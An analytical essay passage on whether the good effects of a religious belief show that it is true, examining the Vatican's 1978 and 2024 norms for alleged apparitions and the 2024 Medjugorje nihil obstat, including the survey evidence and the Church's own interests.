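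James cited figures from the psychologist Edwin Starbuck on how long conversions last. Among 100 members of evangelical churches, 93% of the women and 77% of the men reported some backsliding, but only 6% had lost the faith that their conversion had confirmed. Most of the backsliding was a cooling of enthusiasm, which suggests that strong feeling is a poor guide to what will last. But Starbuck sampled church members, so he probably missed many people whose conversions had failed completely.

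### Can a false belief bear good fruit?

Suppose a heavy drinker hears a preacher say that God will strike him dead if he drinks again. He believes it, stays sober for thirty years and becomes a kind father. His conduct requires sacrifice and lasts for decades, so it would satisfy much of Edwards's twelfth sign. But he would have behaved the same way if the threat were false, as long as he believed it, so his sobriety shows that the belief was useful to him, not that it was true.

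Edwards never relied on conduct alone. He also required the spirit at work to lead people to true doctrine, which he checked against the Bible. James held that an experience must also fit with other well-founded beliefs. Both therefore checked content in some way, but neither check could decide between two doctrines that were equally consistent with their other beliefs.

James sometimes went further, calling the uses of religion the "best arguments that truth is in it" and, in later work, tying truth itself to what works. Bertrand Russell objected in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945) that Santa Claus would then exist, since believing in him works very well. The example is a little unfair to James, who would have pointed out that belief in Santa Claus conflicts with much else that adults know. But it shows that usefulness alone can't be enough.

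People with incompatible beliefs can also live equally well. Edwards thought Quakers were deluded, and they thought much the same of his church. If members of both groups lived honest and generous lives, their conduct could not show that both were right about the inner light.

Judging whose conduct was better is also hard. Edwards owned enslaved people, and his congregation did not treat this as evidence against his faith. The Quaker John Woolman spent decades urging other Quakers to free the people they enslaved. Most readers today would say Woolman behaved better in this respect, but that doesn't prove his theology, and many Quakers of his time were slaveholders too.

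The good results of a belief are evidence that it is true when they depend on its truth. If a woman apologises to her estranged sister because she believes her sister will forgive her, the sister's answer tests the belief. But if she becomes gentler because she believes God has forgiven her, she would be just as gentle if he had not.

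## The Vatican's rules for reported apparitions

When people in a Catholic bishop's diocese report that the Virgin Mary is appearing to them, pilgrims may arrive within days, and he must decide whether priests may say Mass for them at the site, although he can't verify what the visionaries saw. The Vatican's doctrinal office issued rules for such cases in 1978 and replaced them in May 2024. The old rules let bishops use an apparition's good effects as evidence that it was real. Under the new rules, bishops use those effects mainly to decide whether to permit devotion, and usually leave open whether the apparition was real.

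### What investigators examine

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Norms Regarding the Manner of Proceeding in the Discernment of Presumed Apparitions* (1978) set out three steps. The bishop first judged the event by a list of criteria. If the result was favourable, he could permit public devotion on the basis that "for now, nothing stands in the way". He could later rule on whether the event was supernatural, giving special weight to the devotion's spiritual fruits.

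The office is now the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Its *Norms for Proceeding in the Discernment of Alleged Supernatural Phenomena* (2024) keep most of the criteria and add some.

| Concerns | Criterion | 1978 | Changes in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Did something happen? | It must be at least very probable | It should also be unpredictable, so that the visionaries clearly did not initiate it |
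| Source | Character and soundness | Mental balance, honesty and obedience to the Church count in favour; mental disorder and gravely immoral acts count against | The reputation of other witnesses matters too |
| Source | Motive | Pursuit of profit counts against | So does pursuit of power, fame or other personal interest |
| Content | Doctrine | The message should be free of error | Little change |
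| Effects | Fruits | Prayer, conversions and charity count in favour | So do new priests, monks and nuns, and greater unity in the Church |
| Effects | Harm | Gravely immoral acts by followers count against | So does division in the Church; using visions to control or abuse people is especially grave |

Neither document assigns weights to its criteria, so two bishops with the same evidence could reach different conclusions. A doctrinal error doesn't automatically disqualify a reported apparition, because the visionary may have unconsciously added something to a true revelation. On this point the 1978 rules cite Ignatius's warning about resolutions people form while still feeling the effects of a spiritual consolation.

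### Permission instead of a verdict

The 2024 rules mainly changed what a bishop can conclude. He now proposes one of six conclusions, and the Dicastery must approve it before he announces it.

| Conclusion | When it applies | What the bishop does |
|---|---|---|
| *Nihil obstat* (nothing stands in the way) | Many good signs and no serious risks so far | May promote the devotion, including pilgrimages |
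| *Prae oculis habeatur* | Important good signs, but some confusion or possible risks | Examines it further and corrects doctrine if necessary |
| *Curatur* | Significant problems, but also good fruits and a wide following | Neither bans nor encourages it, and looks for other forms of devotion |
| *Sub mandato* | The devotion is good, but a person or group is misusing it | Takes charge of it, or a delegate does |
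| *Prohibetur et obstruatur* | Some good elements, but very serious risks | Publicly forbids people to follow it and explains why |
| *Declaratio de non supernaturalitate* | Concrete proof of fabrication or error | Declares that it is not supernatural |

Only the last conclusion settles whether the event was supernatural, and it is always negative. A pope can authorise a special procedure that ends in a positive ruling, but the Dicastery expects this to be rare. This asymmetry makes sense because a bishop can conclude that an event was not supernatural if the visionary admits to lying, or if the blood on a crucifix turns out to be hers. Conversions can't prove that an event was supernatural, because a false story can also convert people.

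The Dicastery still draws one conclusion about God from the fruits. When it grants a *nihil obstat*, it recognises signs that the Holy Spirit is at work "in the midst" of the events, but adds that this does not mean the Spirit is working "through" them. God may be helping the pilgrims even if nobody appeared to the visionaries.

The Church can leave open where an apparition came from because its doctrine does not depend on the answer. Catholic World Report's *The grotto and the Gospel* (2026) explains that Catholics regard God's public revelation as complete in Jesus, so even a recognised apparition, like the one at Lourdes, adds nothing to that revelation. Catholics are free to ignore a private vision.

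### Why the rules changed

The Dicastery gives several reasons for the change. Reaching a verdict on an apparition's origin took so long that the Church had officially resolved no more than six cases since 1950. Some bishops had also told Catholics that they must believe in an apparition, which contradicts Church teaching. When the Vatican authorised a bishop's ruling, it sometimes asked him not to mention its involvement, which confused bishops elsewhere who wanted guidance.

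The most striking reason is a case in which the Church contradicted itself. In 1956 a bishop ruled that alleged apparitions were not supernatural, and the Vatican agreed and repeated the negative judgment in 1974. But a later bishop approved the devotion in 1996, and in 2002 another declared the apparitions supernatural. In 2020 another bishop restored the negative judgment at the Vatican's request. The Dicastery doesn't name the place, but the details match the "Lady of All Nations" in Amsterdam.

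Reversals are still possible under the new rules, since the Dicastery can withdraw a permission if problems appear. But a bishop who withdraws one only has to say that circumstances have changed, not that his predecessor was wrong about what happened. Hill, in *Vatican releases Supernatural Standard Operating Procedures*, is more sceptical and sees an office managing its workload and public relations. The Dicastery's complaints about delay and confusion partly support her, though an office that keeps issuing contradictory verdicts has good reason to issue fewer of them.

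### The Medjugorje decision

In June 1981 a group of young people in Medjugorje, a village in what is now Bosnia and Herzegovina, reported seeing the Virgin Mary. Six became known as the visionaries, and the reported messages have continued for over four decades. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the Note “The Queen of Peace”* (2024) recounts how successive investigators disagreed. In 1986 a diocesan commission voted 11 to 4 that a supernatural origin had not been established. A Vatican commission under Cardinal Camillo Ruini, which reported in 2014, voted 13 to 1 that the first seven apparitions were supernatural, with one member undecided. Twelve members were undecided about the later apparitions, and two voted against a supernatural origin.

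The Vatican's doctrinal office reportedly took the opposite view of the same events. According to The Catholic Herald's *Report claims Vatican firmly voted against Medjugorje in 2016*, 21 of its members voted that the events were not supernatural, 9 that they were, and 3 that the evidence was insufficient. The figures come from an Italian journalist who did not name his source, according to Catholic Culture's *CDF members, in 2016, voted against supernatural origin of Medjugorje events*. Catholic Online's *Bishop claims Marian apparitions in Medjugorje are FALSE* (2017) reported that the local bishop also insisted that year that these were "not true apparitions".

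Five members of the Ruini commission voted that the effects were positive, six that they were mixed but mostly positive, and three that they were mixed. None considered them mainly harmful. The 2024 rules allowed the Vatican to act on these findings without settling the dispute about the apparitions' origin, and in September 2024 it agreed to a *nihil obstat*.

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *The Queen of Peace* (2024), the Note that explains the decision, lists the fruits. They include conversions, returns to Mass and confession, reconciled couples, new priests, and charities for orphans and people with addictions. But the Dicastery also devotes 11 of the Note's 42 paragraphs to problems in the messages:

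- A message of May 1982 announced Mary's final appearances on earth, yet more messages followed.
- A message of 1984 gave 5 August as her two-thousandth birthday and told people to prepare for three days without working.
- Others scolded the parish for not following her instructions, as if she wanted to take over from its priest and council.
- Some called her the "mediatrix" between people and God, a role that the Church reserves for Jesus.
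- Many urged people so insistently to listen to the messages that the Dicastery saw a risk of "a dependence and an excessive expectation".

### How the Vatican reconciled the fruits with the messages

The Dicastery found most of the messages edifying and told Catholics to read the doubtful ones in light of the rest. It interpreted the 1982 announcement as a call not to put off conversion. It attributed orders like the one about the birthday to the visionaries' own wishes and said Catholics could reasonably ignore them.

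The messages can be sorted this way without knowing who sent them. A call to forgive one's neighbour is good advice whoever wrote it, but an order to stop work for three days in August has authority only if it came from Mary. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the Dicastery, told journalists that the Church accepts the published messages only as edifying texts, not as private revelations.

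However, reading the messages as a whole makes it easy to excuse the bad ones. Mary would presumably have known in 1982 whether she was going to appear again, so the failed announcement is evidence against the visionaries' account. The Dicastery can set that evidence aside because it isn't ruling on their account, but a pilgrim deciding whether to believe the visionaries should consider it.

Fernández's answer to the worry about dependence is also weak. He points out that several messages tell people to read the Gospel instead of looking for extraordinary things. But people can come to rely on a source even if it tells them not to, especially if new messages keep coming.

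The permission has conditions that address some of these problems. Every published collection of the messages must include the Note as an introduction, and the Vatican's representative in Medjugorje must authorise any new message before publication. Pilgrims must be told that the purpose of the pilgrimage is not to meet the visionaries. Other bishops can still restrict the devotion in their own dioceses.

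Even so, it is debatable whether Medjugorje deserved the most favourable conclusion. The second most favourable, *prae oculis habeatur*, fits it rather well, since it is for cases with important good signs and some confusion, where doctrine may need clarifying. Fernández acknowledged important problems in five or six dioceses, but considered these a small part of a worldwide devotion with thousands of groups.

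### Benefits from the setting

A pilgrim to Medjugorje spends several days away from work and family quarrels, praying, going to confession and meeting others who hope to change. Any of this might help, whether or not Mary appeared there. The Dicastery notes that the spiritual fruits occur mostly during pilgrimages, not in meetings with the visionaries.

The Vatican regards this as a reason to permit the pilgrimages. At the press conference, Fernández quoted Joseph Ratzinger, the future Pope Benedict XVI, who said in 1985 that early Christians made fruitful pilgrimages to places whose traditions a modern critic might doubt.

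An invented example shows how one might separate the effect of the messages from that of the setting. Of 100 people who have fallen out with a relative, 10 would make peace within a year if they stayed at home, 27 if they went on an ordinary religious retreat, and 30 if they went to Medjugorje. Medjugorje would then add 20 reconciliations compared with staying at home, but an ordinary retreat would add 17. At most 3 could be due to the apparitions or anything else peculiar to Medjugorje. The comparison would be fair only if people were assigned to the three options at random.

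The Vatican offered no such comparison. Andrea Tornielli, a Vatican communications official, presented a survey by the sociologist Luca Pesenti of 1,049 pilgrims who had travelled with one agency in 2015. Nearly half had been there before, and about 94% of those said their lives had changed at least somewhat after their first visit. People whose lives hadn't changed had less reason to go back, so they would be underrepresented among repeat visitors. Tornielli also reported that priests had given out 47.4 million Communions there since 1985. That figure measures attendance and counts the same person again at each Mass.

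Banning the messages but keeping the pilgrimages might not preserve the benefits, though. Many people presumably first heard of the village because of the apparitions, so they may have come because of the messages even if something else helped them.

### The Church's interest in a full shrine

The Catholic Herald concludes that popularity with visitors appears to have decided the Medjugorje case. The 2024 rules do give popular devotions some protection, because under a *curatur* ruling they advise against banning a problematic devotion that has already spread widely and borne spiritual fruit. This is defensible because a ban can hurt sincere people. Vjera i djela's *On The Medjugorje Zealots or how the ‘Gospa’ Contradicts the Madonna*, by Croatian critics of the visionaries, describes similar reasoning behind the treatment of Medjugorje. But the protection also means that promoters who attract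 a large following before the bishop acts may get a milder decision.

The Church also benefits from many of the effects it counts as good, such as confessions, new priests and obedience to bishops. A visitor who thought hard at Medjugorje and then left the Church might consider the trip a success, but investigators would be unlikely to count it among the good fruits. In *Medugorje A Warning*, a traditionalist attack on the apparitions, Davies adds that Catholic media earn money from Medjugorje advertising. The rules treat the pursuit of profit as a warning sign, but neither list of criteria mentions what the Church gains from a busy shrine.

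There is evidence that this interest doesn't always prevail. Two successive local bishops opposed the apparitions that made their diocese famous. By the time of the Medjugorje decision, the Vatican had also issued or confirmed negative rulings in three other cases under the new rules, compared with five permissions. One of the three concerned reported apparitions in Amsterdam, and devotion to them had spread to other countries. The rules bar anyone directly or indirectly involved in a case from the investigating commission, which should exclude the visionaries' friends and business partners. But the bishop who appoints the commission and the Dicastery that approves his decision both belong to the Church.

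### Permission mistaken for approval

Under both sets of rules, bishops must make sure that Catholics don't take permission as a ruling that an apparition is real, which has proved difficult. The day after the Medjugorje decision, Daily Compass ran the headline *Vatican approves Medjugorje but the supernatural is overlooked* (2024), which mentioned both the permission and the lack of a ruling. Mallett's *Medjugorje… and Hairsplitting* describes Catholics arguing over whether they may call Medjugorje "approved". In June 2026 the headline of *45 Jahre Medjugorje*, from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, announced the jubilee "of the apparitions", without the word "alleged".

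The Dicastery asks readers of the Note to understand every mention of Mary's messages as "alleged messages". But it then writes that "it is Gospa herself" (the Croatian title for Our Lady) who puts her messages in perspective. A reader who has forgotten the warning could easily think the Vatican is quoting Mary.

Clearer wording might not be enough, because people also draw conclusions from their own experience. In Pesenti's survey, the share of pilgrims who were at least moderately certain that the apparitions were real rose from 70% before the trip to more than 85% afterwards, and the share who were absolutely certain from 41% to 59%. They travelled nine years before the *nihil obstat*, so it cannot have persuaded them. A few may have learned something new about the events of 1981, but most probably had a good week and took it as a sign that the visionaries were telling the truth.
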